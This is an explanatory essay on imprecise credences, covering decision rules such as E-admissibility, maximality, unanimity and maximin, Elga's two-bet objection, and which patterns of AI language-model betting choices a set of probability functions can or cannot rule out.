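# Can imprecise credences explain away any inconsistent AI behavior?

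## What are imprecise credences, and how are they read off an AI system's choices?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In classical Bayesian theory, a rational agent has one exact credence in every proposition it can entertain, and these credences must form a probability function. Its credences in rain and in no rain, for example, must sum to 1. Theories of imprecise credence instead represent a state of belief with a set of probability functions. If the functions assign different probabilities to a proposition, the agent's credence in it is a range of values.

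Most of this theory concerns people, or rational agents in general, but it is also appealing for AI systems because their answers often fit no single probability function. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the language model GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities for 14 related questions on each of 100 stock-days. A bettor who exploited the mismatches between its answers would have guaranteed an average profit of about 0.2 percent of the money staked, more than rounding could produce. A Dutch book is a package of bets that loses money however things turn out, and credences that obey the probability axioms never justify accepting one. Imprecise credences offer a more charitable explanation of a system's inconsistent choices, which is that its state of belief may leave several choices open. How much this explains depends on how we infer a set of probability functions from the system's choices.

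### One bet in numbers

Credences guide choices only together with utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the credence in each outcome times its utility. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of a bet that costs £5 and pays back £10 if it rains tomorrow, so the agent gains £5 if it rains and loses £5 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent values only money, and values every pound equally. If its credence in rain is 0.6, accepting the bet has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1. Rejecting the bet has an expected utility of 0, so the agent should accept. If its credence is 0.4, accepting has an expected utility of −1, so it should reject. The break-even point is 0.5, so an observer who sees the agent accept can infer that its credence in rain is at least 0.5.

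The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used this inference to measure credences. As *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) recounts, he looked at what people do instead of what they think, and tied the probability of an event to the price a person will pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who will pay at most $0.70 has a credence of 0.7.

### A set in place of a number

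The set of functions that represents an agent's state of belief is what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called its representor and Isaac Levi called a "credal set". The band of a proposition is the range from the lowest value that any function in the representor gives it to the highest. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley suggests thinking of the functions as members of a committee who together hold the agent's opinions. Whatever they all agree on is true of the agent. If every function puts snow in London on New Year's Day at 0.4 or less, the agent's credence in snow is at most 0.4. If the functions disagree about whether snow is more likely than fog, there is no answer to which the agent thinks more likely. The band summarizes the representor but leaves out some information. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails may each have the band 0 to 1, but the bands don't include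 the fact that the values for heads and tails sum to 1 within each function.

Imprecise credences are usually meant for cases where the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts a coin known to be fair, which has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin nobody has ever tossed. A precise Bayesian can easily have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both, although only the first credence is based on evidence. In Adam Elga's example, a man on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste looks made up.

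Precise Bayesians rightly point out that a few tosses will move the credence in the untested coin a lot and the credence in the fair coin hardly at all, so the two credences differ in how they respond to evidence. But this difference gives no reason to prefer betting on the fair coin today, and it leaves no room for declining to bet. If one side of a bet has expected value *e*, the other has −*e*, so an agent with a precise credence must find at least one side acceptable, while an agent with a set of credences can turn down both.

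Some engineers deliberately build sets of this kind into a model. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a language model with several small add-on networks whose differing outputs define a credal set. The model commits to an answer only when exactly one survives comparison across that set. Anyone can inspect such a set, but a system without this component is a harder case because its representor is an outside observer's hypothesis.

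### Attributing beliefs from behavior

The philosophical view behind such hypotheses is interpretationism. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), this is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. An interpreter therefore looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain the system's behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a more demanding version, due to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which the hypothesis must predict the system's actions sufficiently well and treat the system as rational. Philosophers dispute whether language models have credences. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) finds it plausible that they do but considers the evidence inconclusive. *The Outputs of Large Language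 Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) denies that models have the right kinds of intentions, a related mental state.

Behavior never reveals an agent's beliefs separately from its utilities, because different credences combined with different utilities can produce the same choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that if utility can change freely between situations, any pattern of actions counts as rational, because the interpreter can suppose that the agent valued doing exactly what it did in each one. They rule this out by making utility depend only on the action and the true state of the world. They also consider it hard to justify any specific utility for a language model, though the example that follows assumes one.

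### The ticket example

Suppose a language model does not know whether a proposition R is true. It is offered a ticket that pays $1 if R is true and nothing otherwise, at ten prices from $0.05 to $0.95 in steps of $0.10. At each price, the model may buy, decline or refuse to answer. Assume that it values every dollar equally. For a probability function that assigns R probability *c*, buying at price *p* has an expected value of *c* − *p*, and not buying has an expected value of 0. A model with the single credence 0.5 therefore buys at the five lowest prices and declines at the five highest.

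If the model instead has a representor with the band 0.35 to 0.65, inclusive, buying at $0.45 is worth −$0.10 according to the lowest function and +$0.20 according to the highest. There is no longer a single expected value to maximize, so the interpreter needs a linking rule, which specifies the choices a representor permits, requires or forbids. The literature contains many such rules, and four of them matter here.

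Under the permissive rule, also called E-admissibility, the model may choose any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the representor. At $0.25 and below, buying has the higher expected utility under every function, so the model must buy. From $0.35 to $0.65, it may buy or not, because each option is best under at least one function (at $0.35 and $0.65, the two options tie under one function). From $0.75 up, it must not buy.

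Maximality rules out an option only if a single alternative is better under every function. When there are only two payoffs to compare, it permits the same choices as the permissive rule at each price.

The unanimity rule is more cautious. The model takes a bet only if every function favors it, and otherwise turns it down. This fits an interpretation of the band that Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, takes from the statistician Peter Walley, in which the agent will pay at most a gamble's lowest expected value. Our example separates declining from refusing to answer, so the rule needs a convention for when the model does each. The simplest is that the model buys if every function favors buying, declines if every function favors declining, and otherwise refuses to answer. It then buys at prices up to $0.25, declines from $0.75, and refuses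 to answer at the four prices in between.

Under maximin, the model chooses the option with the better worst-case expected value. For buying, that value is 0.35 − *p*. The model buys at prices up to $0.25, may or may not buy at $0.35, and does not buy at any higher price.

| Price of the ticket | Permissive rule and maximality | Unanimity rule | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 to $0.25 | must buy | buys | must buy |
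| $0.35 | may buy or not | refuses to answer | may buy or not |
| $0.45 to $0.65 | may buy or not | refuses to answer | must not buy |
| $0.75 to $0.95 | must not buy | declines | must not buy |

Declining and refusing to answer both leave the model's money unchanged, so the permissive rule, maximality and maximin do not distinguish between them. A refusal is evidence only under the unanimity rule with the convention just given.

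Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues observe in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the permissive rule, maximality and maximin all become ordinary maximization of expected utility if the representor shrinks to one function. With larger sets and more than two options, the rules easily give different results. Troffaes has an example with six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One is a sure gain of 2.35. Another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, which is better than 2.35 whenever heads is less probable than about 0.41. A third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, which is better than 2.35 whenever heads is more probable than 0.35. At every probability in the band, at least one other gamble beats the sure gain, so the permissive rule forbids it. Maximality allows it because no single gamble beats it across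 the whole band. Maximin requires it because its worst case is the best of the six. An observer who saw an agent take the sure gain would have to specify which rule the agent follows before judging whether the choice fits the band.

Maximin can also explain choices that no precise credence can. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires a higher credence in red than in blue, and the second requires the reverse. But if the band for blue runs from 0 to 2/3, maximin produces both preferences. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". Ellsberg's problem is the respectable precedent for using a set of credences to explain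 choices that look inconsistent.

The permissive rule offers a weaker kind of explanation. Bradley distinguishes rules that endorse the remaining options from rules that only reject the others, as a vegetarian rejects the meat dishes on a menu without judging the remaining dishes equally good. If the permissive rule only rejects options, an interpreter who applies it at $0.45 has shown that buying was not a mistake, but not why the model bought or whether it will buy next time.

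### What the data look like

Researchers get three kinds of choice data from AI systems. The most common is the forced choice. Smolin and Wilder offer language models bets that gain 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event happens and lose one point otherwise, which is equivalent to offering the ticket at about $0.33, $0.20, $0.10 and $0.05. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accept or decline contracts, and the experimenters check whether the decisions fit the models' own estimates of their chances of success. In a forced choice, a system with no preference still has to pick something, and its pick looks just like a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to distinguish indifference from imprecise credences. If the model is indifferent between buying and declining at $0.45, it should buy when the price drops by one cent, whereas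 the cut makes no difference if its probability functions disagree.

Refusals seem closer to suspended judgment, but they have many causes. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that the model GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused 11.7 percent of 168,322 lists and yes/no questions, giving neither probabilities nor a reason. It refused 46 percent of the lists of random choices and well under 1 percent of the yes/no questions. When the experimenters repeated one refused request with a "none of the above" choice added, the model answered, which suggests that it had refused because no option fit. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, counts content-policy refusals, disclaimers of uncertainty and unreadable answers together, and most of the refusals on its word-lookup questions concerned copyright. It also scores every refusal on a four-option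 question as 25 percent confidence, which records the refusal as a precise credence.

The remaining kind is repeated samples of one question. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keeling and Street describe how researchers usually infer confidence from such samples. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 independent trials, researchers credit it with a confidence of about 95 percent. In the ticket example, the model might buy 60 times out of 100 at $0.45. The permissive rule allows both buying and declining at that price, but it gives no reason to expect 60 purchases rather than 10 or 90.

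Two rival accounts explain such a record without imprecise credences. On the noise reading, the system has one stable credence or ranking, and its choices contain random error. On the fragmentation reading, the system has several separate belief states, and which one guides a given choice depends on the context.

Smolin and Wilder address a similar problem with precise credences. They point out that even a single number can encode arbitrary behavior if the function from belief to action is flexible enough, so they restrict that function. With a representor, which is a set of probability functions, the belief state itself is flexible. Whenever a choice doesn't fit, the interpreter can add a probability function that favors it. If nothing limits these additions, some set will fit almost any behavior. A description that would have fit the opposite choices equally well gives no information about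 the system.

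## How can a larger set of probabilities fit any inconsistent choices?

Suppose the language model in the ticket example buys the ticket at $0.65 but declines the same ticket at $0.35. Buying at $0.65 maximizes expected value only if the model's credence in R is at least 0.65, and declining at $0.35 does so only if its credence is at most 0.35. No single credence meets both conditions. The model also overpays, since buying at $0.35 and declining at $0.65 would have left it with the same ticket and $0.30 more, whether or not R is true.

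Under the permissive rule, the two choices are easy to fit. The representor needs one function that assigns R a probability of 0.65 or more, which makes buying permissible, and one that assigns R 0.35 or less, which makes declining permissible. The band 0.35 to 0.65 is wide enough, although the model's choice at each price only ties for best. The band 0.3 to 0.7 avoids the ties.

The same method works for any record of choices about this ticket, however long. One function gives R a probability at least as high as the highest price the model paid, which accounts for every purchase. Another gives R a probability no higher than the lowest price the model turned down, which accounts for every decision not to buy. This works even if the model bought and declined at the same price on different occasions.

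### Why adding functions never hurts

Under the permissive rule, adding functions to a representor never makes a permissible option impermissible. If a function *P* makes an option permissible, *P* stays in the set when the interpreter adds others, and it gives the same expected utilities as before. So if the interpreter checks choices one at a time, every choice that fit the original set also fits the larger one, and more choices may fit.

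As the band of probabilities widens, the rule forbids fewer patterns of choices. At the ten prices from $0.05 to $0.95, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of buying and not buying. A model with a single credence buys below some cutoff and not above it, so all single credences together account for only 11 patterns. The band from 0.35 to 0.65 alone allows 16, because the model can either buy or not buy at four of the prices. A band from 0 to 1 allows all 1,024.

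Maximality has the same property, because it permits an option if, for each alternative, the option has at least as much expected utility under some function in the set, and those functions stay in the set when it grows. The proof does not work for maximin or the unanimity rule, under which a larger set can fit the choices worse.

### What the vacuous set still forbids

When there are only two options, the vacuous set permits either one unless the other is better in every state. The set contains every probability function, including, for each possible state of the world, one that assigns that state probability 1. If option *a* does at least as well as option *b* in some state, the function that assigns that state probability 1 gives *a* at least as high an expected utility as *b*, so *a* is permissible. If *b* does better in every state, *b* has the higher expected utility under every function,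 because expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities in the different states, and the permissive rule forbids *a*.

The rule then forbids very little. The model may pay $0.95 for the ticket, because R might be true, and may decline it at $0.05, because R might be false. The rule still forbids paying $1.05 for a ticket that returns at most $1, and turning down a free ticket that comes with five cents in cash.

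With three or more options, the permissive rule forbids slightly more. Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) describes an agent who is clueless about a proposition X and has three options: save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for sure. Neither gamble beats the sure option in both states. But if X has probability *x*, the gambles save 100*x* and 100(1 − *x*) lives on average, and at least one of these numbers is 50 or more. Under every probability function, then, at least one gamble does better than saving one life, so the rule forbids the sure option however large the set is. The sure option would have to save at least 50 lives to be permissible.

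The number 50 is what the agent could get by tossing a fair coin and taking one gamble on heads and the other on tails. A lottery like this, which picks between options with fixed probabilities, is called a mixture. In general, with finitely many options and states, the vacuous set forbids an option exactly when some mixture of the other options does better in every state. The mixture need not be on the menu, because it is only used as a test.

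One half of the proof shows that an option is never the best on the menu if a mixture of options on the menu does better in every state. Such a mixture has a higher expected utility than the option under every probability function. Because the mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, at least one part must also beat the option under each function.

The other half of the argument uses a game between two players. The first picks an alternative to beat the option by as much as possible, and the second picks a probability function to keep that margin as small as possible. If the option is not best under any function, the first player can always win by choosing after seeing the opponent's function. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the first player can do equally well by committing beforehand to a suitable lottery over the alternatives. That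 lottery beats the option under every function, including those that assign probability 1 to a single state. Thornley traces the result to a 1984 paper by Pearce, which covers any closed set of functions that contains all the weighted averages of its members.

Even these exceptions depend on holding utilities fixed. Paying $1.05 for the ticket makes sense if the model's utility function assigns ten cents of value to owning a ticket. The interpreter can even suppose that the model is indifferent between all outcomes. Every option then ties for best under every probability function, so a single credence fits any behavior. Yamin and colleagues' requirement that utility depend only on the action and the true state allows this, because a constant utility satisfies it. Choices can therefore count as evidence about credences only if the interpreter restricts the utilities on independent grounds.

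### One function for all the choices, or one for each

The permissive reading is so flexible because it lets different probability functions fit different choices. It succeeds if each choice fits at least one function in the set, whereas a precise reading needs a single function that fits every choice. If a new choice fits none of the functions in the set, anyone using the permissive reading can add one that fits.

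The size of the representor matters only because the permissive rule lets a different function account for each choice. If the interpreter instead required one function to fit the whole record, enlarging the set would help only if one of the new functions fitted every choice by itself, and the rest of the set would then be unnecessary. Under this requirement, no set would fit both the purchase at $0.65 and the decision to decline at $0.35.

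Maximality is even looser than the permissive rule. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defines both rules. The permissive rule requires some function to rank the chosen option at least as high as every alternative. Maximality requires only that, for each alternative, some function ranks the chosen option at least as high, and that function can differ between alternatives. Maximality therefore permits saving one life in Thornley's example and taking the sure gain in Troffaes's coin example, although no function ranks either option best on its menu.

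### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to permissive rules, from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), uses the same pattern. An agent receives two offers in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if R is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if R is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent values only money, knows from the start that both offers are coming, and does not change its opinion of R between them.

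| | If R is true | If R is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Accept only Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Accept only Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Reject both bets | $0 | $0 |

For an agent with a single credence *c* in R, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*c* and Bet B has an expected value of 25*c* − 10. Rejecting A makes sense only if *c* is at least 0.6, and rejecting B only if *c* is at most 0.4, so no single credence justifies rejecting both. As in the ticket example, accepting Bet A amounts to selling a $25 ticket on R for $15, or 60 cents on the dollar, and accepting Bet B amounts to buying one for $10, or 40 cents on the dollar.

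Now suppose the agent has the band 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is worth $12.50 under the lowest function and −$5 under the highest, while Bet B is worth −$7.50 under the lowest and $10 under the highest. If the agent considers each bet separately, the permissive rule lets it reject A because of the function at 0.8 and then reject B because of the function at 0.1. It then gets nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed it $5.

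Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would do this, and admits that his only support for this premise is asking readers to picture the case vividly. Isaac Levi, who developed a version of the permissive rule, accepted that a rational agent could. Writing about a similar case, he denied that the agent must choose in a way that "optimizes relative to the same probability distribution" in both decisions. In his view, rationality allows a different probability function for each choice.

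A stricter rule would avoid the problem, such as having the agent bet according to the midpoint of its band, which here is 0.45. But then the agent would have to value a $100 ticket on R at exactly $45, and Elga argues that if the evidence is too thin to support an exact credence, it is also too thin to support an exact price. Defenders of imprecise credences need a rule that leaves Bet B optional when it is offered alone but does not let the agent reject both bets.

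### Judging the whole sequence

One reply is to judge sequences of choices as well as single ones. Rejecting A and rejecting B may each be permissible even though rejecting both is not. A related proposal is that an agent who rejects A should plan at that point to accept B, and then follow the plan. A third is that acting narrows the band. Rejecting A would remove every function that does not permit it, leaving the band 0.6 to 0.8, and the agent would then have to accept B.

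Elga rejects all three. The narrowing proposal requires agents to change their minds without new evidence. Someone unsure whether it will rain would have to become confident of rain after choosing a poncho, or confident of dry weather after choosing a suede jacket. Against the other two proposals, Elga describes Sally, who cares only about money. She considers Bet B in two situations, one where she has already rejected Bet A and one where she has never heard of it. Her beliefs about rain and what she stands to gain or lose from Bet B are the same in both. Elga concludes that rejecting B cannot be irrational in one situation and rational in the other. If breaking a plan doesn't bother Sally, a rule against doing so is arbitrary.

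People still debate this argument. Grilo's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, summarizes and endorses Elga's paper. In the comments, Evan LaForge objected that an agent who knows about both bets faces one decision with four possible results. It can see that accepting both beats rejecting both, so it can rule out rejecting both and choose freely among the other three. Michael St Jules reasoned backward from the second bet. Only rejecting A leaves a chance of ending up with neither bet, which is a reason to accept A. Grilo answered that imprecise credences are supposed to leave A optional. St Jules replied that they do when A is offered alone, but not when the agent knows that B will follow.

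This reply seems right about Bet A, but it doesn't settle what Sally should do if she has already rejected it. Another commenter cited a 1988 theorem by the economist Peter Hammond about an agent that judges plans only by their consequences, carries out the plans it makes, and treats what remains of any decision as a new decision. If such an agent can face any finite series of decisions, it will behave as if it were maximizing expected utility with one probability function. Someone who judges whole sequences can escape the theorem by holding that the past is relevant, but the case of Sally is an argument that it isn't.

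All three proposals again require an interpreter to find one function that fits every choice, at least within one sequence. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) describes the sequence proposal as requiring an agent's choices throughout a sequence to maximize expected utility relative to some function in its range. Narrowing has the same effect, because a function survives only if it permits everything the agent has done so far. But researchers often put each question to a language model in a separate conversation, where it has no record of its earlier choices. Each choice is then a sequence of one, and none of these proposals reduces the number of patterns that a large set can fit.

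### Maximin with foresight

Elga's argument fails against maximin if the agent thinks ahead. Maximin would reject either bet if it were offered alone, because the worst case is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B. Mahtani reasons backward from the second bet. An agent that has accepted A will accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, whereas A alone has a worst case of −$5. An agent that has rejected A will also reject B, because B alone has a worst case of −$7.50 and rejecting it is worth $0. An agent that can predict this knows that accepting A leads to $5 and rejecting A leads to nothing, so it accepts A and then B.

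In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that the argument fails against maximin, but notes as an odd drawback that the rule sometimes requires agents to pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler proves that an agent using maximin will not reject both bets, whatever its band, if it is certain that it will choose rationally later, that its opinion of R will not change, and that it will remember its first choice.

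Under the permissive rule, even an agent that thinks ahead may reject both bets. Whatever the agent does about Bet A, the rule may allow it to accept or reject B, so it can't work out in advance which it will do. Suppose it thinks it equally likely to accept or reject B, whatever it does about A. Under the function at 0.8, accepting A leads either to $5 or to an expected loss of $5, for an average of $0. Rejecting A leads either to B alone, worth $10, or to nothing, for an average of $5. Rejecting A is therefore permissible, and once the agent has done so, the function at 0.1 makes it permissible to reject B as well. Chandler proves that an agent who follows either the permissive rule or maximality may be unable to predict its own next choice from its beliefs, its values and the rule. An observer who knew all three might be unable to predict it either, and Mahtani argues that such an agent's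 betting will be unstable.

Sarah Moss offers a different defense, which Lennertz explains in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022). Moss holds that an agent with imprecise credences must identify with one precise credence function whenever it acts, but may identify with another one later. Moss imagines someone who cannot decide whether their elderly mother would be happier living with them or with a sister in a distant city. One day they lean towards their own home and refuse to trade five bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next day they lean towards the sister's and refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have gained them a ticket, but Moss thinks they simply changed their mind, and that this is not irrational.

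Lennertz points out that if an agent may identify with any function at any time, Moss's rule permits exactly what the permissive rule permits. Moss avoids this by claiming that people usually cannot switch functions quickly or without effort, so they can rarely reject both of Elga's bets in a row. Because that claim is about human psychology, an interpreter would need evidence of how readily a language model switches before applying it to the model, and there is no obvious reason to expect a delay between separate conversations.

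### Irrational, or impossible to refute?

Elga's complaint is about which choices an agent may rationally make when we already know its band. The complaint that imprecise credences can explain away any behavior is about what we can infer about the band from the agent's choices. Elga does not make this second complaint, and an answer to one may not answer the other.

An agent can be irrational by Elga's standard and still be easy to predict. Suppose an agent with the band 0.1 to 0.8 applies the unanimity rule to each bet separately. It turns down A because A has negative expected value at 0.8, and B because B has negative expected value at 0.1. It therefore forgoes the certain $5 and fails Elga's standard, but an observer who saw it accept either bet would know that the description was wrong. Another agent might satisfy Elga's standard by never rejecting both bets when they come together,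 but follow the permissive rule whenever a choice comes alone. With a wide enough band, its isolated choices could still be almost anything.

Elga's thesis also applies only to perfectly rational agents. Elga notes that the argument doesn't threaten some of the same theories if they are read as accounts of how imprecise credences should guide a non-ideal agent, and in the forum thread Grilo accepts imprecise credences for limited agents such as humans. Current language models are surely not perfectly rational, so a model could reject both bets and still have imprecise credences. Whether this objection matters to an interpreter depends on the version of interpretationism. If a good interpretation must make the system rational, as Goldstein and Lederman require, an interpreter who excuses the lost $5 has to defend Levi's view that rejecting both bets is rational. If it only has to explain behavior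 well, the interpreter can admit that the model made a mistake, but still needs choices that could have counted against the interpretation.

### The forum debate about maximality

Critics of maximality on online forums argue that, in practice, the rule gives nearly the same advice as a single credence if the representor is narrow. If the representor is wide enough that an agent needn't know much about the probabilities, they say, almost every option does well under some function in it, so the rule permits almost everything. Defenders reply that this objection assumes a deeply uncertain agent must have some idea of what to do, which is the point in dispute. They add that an agent can first exclude the worst options and then apply other principles to the rest. The critics doubt that the set then adds anything, because if those principles make the agent act like someone with a single credence,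 only its internal states differ.

The debate grew in August 2026 during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an event about a series of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni argues that we understand the consequences of our actions too poorly to prefer any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. This argument relies on comparing expected values under every function in a representor, as maximality does. The near-universal permission that critics see as a defect is therefore close to the conclusion DiGiovanni defends.

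Thornley replied with the three-option example. If an agent can toss a coin between the two gambles, the toss is better than the sure option of saving one life under every function, so even an agent who follows maximality has a reason not to choose the sure option. Thornley proposed that agents should avoid any action that is best under no function and choose one that is uniquely best under some function, which comes close to the permissive rule. Thornley argued that this would exclude many ordinary actions, such as donating $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Reflecting on the evidence could hardly show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01, so $5 is apparently never the best amount.

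One reader objected to the test because an action counts as never best only if, under every function, something else is strictly better. An action that is better than neither $4.99 nor $5.01 could still be exactly as good as both. Thornley agreed that the test does not work and proposed asking instead whether reflection could show an action to be best or tied for best, which is much harder to answer. Another commenter observed that the more varied the functions in a representor are, the more actions are uniquely best under one of them, so the rule gives the least guidance to the agents who know least. Thornley accepted this but still expected the rule to exclude many actions. Without the test, the discussion gives little reason to expect this for very wide sets.

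The same commenter also questioned Thornley's conclusion that clueless agents end up "almost back to where we began", picking a function and maximizing expected value. An agent with a precise credence has to use the same function for every decision, while an agent with a representor can switch functions between decisions. Thornley conceded that "almost" may have been an overstatement.

All of this concerns what an uncertain agent should do, and DiGiovanni does not infer credences from choices. *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, another entry in the competition, quotes one of DiGiovanni's background posts saying that the degrees of belief the post studies are not the betting odds we would accept. DiGiovanni can therefore treat a set of probabilities that permits nearly every choice as an accurate picture of how little we know. Someone who infers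 such a set from a language model's bets cannot do the same, because any bets the model made would have fit the set.

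## What behavior could an imprecise reading still rule out?

Under the unanimity rule, an interpreter can no longer fit every record by adding functions to the representor. Buying and declining each require all the functions to agree, so adding a function to explain one choice can break the agreement needed for another.

### Bounds from purchases and refusals

Suppose the model buys at $0.25, refuses to answer at $0.45 and $0.55, and declines at $0.75. Each response limits where the band for R can begin and end.

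| Response | What it implies about the band |
|---|---|
| Buys at $0.25 | The lower end is above 0.25 |
| Refuses at $0.45 | The lower end is at most 0.45, and the upper end at least 0.45 |
| Refuses at $0.55 | The lower end is at most 0.55, and the upper end at least 0.55 |
| Declines at $0.75 | The upper end is below 0.75 |

The lower end must therefore be above 0.25 and at most 0.45, and the upper end must be at least 0.55 and below 0.75. Refusals limit how narrow the band can be, while purchases and declines limit how wide it can be. Also offering the ticket at $0.35 and $0.65 would locate both ends more precisely.

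No set of probability functions now fits the model that buys at $0.65 and declines at $0.35. To buy, every function in the set must give R more than 0.65, and to decline, every function must give R less than 0.35. Adding functions doesn't help, because those already in the set must still meet both conditions. Maximin also rules out this pattern, because it uses only the lowest value for R, which would have to be at least 0.65 to allow buying and at most 0.35 to allow declining.

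Three possible responses at each of ten prices give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns. A pattern fits some band only if the purchases come at the lowest prices, any refusals at the next lowest, and the declines at the highest. Only 66 patterns meet this condition, and each band fits exactly one of them. The vacuous set, which allowed all 1,024 patterns of buying and not buying under the permissive rule, now allows only a refusal at every price.

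These bounds depend on giving the model a separate way to refuse. In a forced choice, a model that follows the unanimity rule buys only at prices below the lower end of its band, just as a model with a single credence at that point would. To find the upper end, the experimenter has to sell tickets on not-R too. A model with the band 0.35 to 0.65 would pay almost $0.35 for a ticket on R and the same for one on not-R, or almost $0.70 for the pair. For a model with a single credence, the two break-even prices always add up to $1.

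### What remains trivial

A model that refuses every ticket still fits the vacuous set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point from the philosopher Jon Williamson, who objects to measuring beliefs by the bets an agent will accept on one side only, because someone may turn down everything except extremely favorable odds, which tells us little about their credences.

The vacuous set does have one testable consequence, which is that a model with it will keep refusing no matter what it learns, short of proof. Suppose the model refuses at all ten prices and then receives evidence that is nine times as likely if R is true as if R is false. If each function updates by Bayes' theorem, its odds on R increase ninefold. A function at 0.1 moves to 0.5, but those at 0 and 1 don't move. The functions in between still cover every value, so the band remains 0 to 1, a problem known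 as belief inertia. If the model starts buying at $0.25, that rules out the vacuous set but not the band 0.05 to 0.95. That band also fits the earlier refusals, and the evidence raises its lower end to about 0.32.

An imprecise reading also rules out nothing if the interpreter may change rules from one choice to the next. With the vacuous set, the permissive rule accounts for any purchase or decline at these prices and the unanimity rule accounts for any refusal, so together they fit all 59,049 patterns. The interpreter therefore has to use one rule for the whole record, and preferably choose it before seeing the record.

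### Unstable betting

The permissive rule excludes more behavior if we combine it with a claim about repeated choices. Mahtani argues that agents with imprecise credences typically bet in an unstable way. You might gladly pay one cent for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a certain New Year's Day, and refuse to pay 99 cents, but waver at 45 cents. If you buy at 45 cents, you could easily have declined with the same evidence and preferences. If the ticket instead paid $1 when a fair coin lands heads, you would waver only at exactly 50 cents.

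Mahtani proposes that the prices at which an agent's choices are unstable match its band. An agent with the band 0.1 to 0.8 would reliably buy below $0.10 and reliably decline above $0.80. At prices in between, it might buy or decline, and its choices may change over time. Mahtani imagines a bookmaker who offers tickets at 50 and 51 cents, loses the betting slips, and returns five minutes later with the same offers. Someone might accept both tickets the first time and reject both the second time.

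Mahtani is writing about people, whose choices we cannot rerun, but an experimenter can make a language model the same offer in a hundred fresh conversations. If the interpreter widens the band to cover an odd purchase at $0.85, Mahtani's claim implies that the model's choices should also vary at $0.75 and at every lower price in the band. Reliable choices therefore limit how wide the band can be, much as purchases and declines do under the unanimity rule. A hundred purchases in a hundred runs would be fairly good evidence that a price lies outside the band, since a model with even a 3 percent chance of declining would buy every time in only about one such set of runs in twenty.

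The test is more complicated for language models because their choices vary partly with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise buy 60 times out of 100 may buy every time, even though its evidence and preferences haven't changed. The experimenter could instead vary irrelevant features of the prompt, which fits Mahtani's remark that people who waver can be swayed by irrelevant features of their surroundings.

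Mahtani calls instability typical of imprecise credences but does not call it necessary. An agent might adopt an arbitrary policy of accepting every bet that its evidence and preferences leave open. Its choices would then be stable at every price, and training could plausibly give a language model such a habit. Offering the model tickets on not-R as well as R would reveal the habit. With the band 0.35 to 0.65, the model would pay $0.65 for each ticket, spending $1.30 on a pair that returns exactly $1.

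Mahtani also doubts whether fixed rules such as maximin allow for unstable choices. Once we specify an agent's beliefs and preferences, maximin determines what it should do except when options tie, so a rational agent that follows the rule should choose the same way each time. If unstable betting is characteristic of imprecise credences, maximin seems to misdescribe the agents it is meant for. Mahtani thinks this objection is worth pursuing but leaves it open, because defenders could reply that the agent's beliefs or preferences are themselves unstable or vague, or that the rule is only a model of rational behavior that nobody follows literally.

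The same doubt applies to the unanimity rule, which requires a refusal every time the price falls inside the band. A model that buys 50 times out of 100 at $0.45 fits the permissive rule with Mahtani's addition but contradicts the unanimity rule. A model that refuses all 100 times fits the unanimity rule but shows no instability. Mahtani asks why we would say that someone lacks precise credences if their betting were perfectly stable. Reliable refusals would be one reason, and a steady preference for the known odds in Ellsberg's urn would be another.

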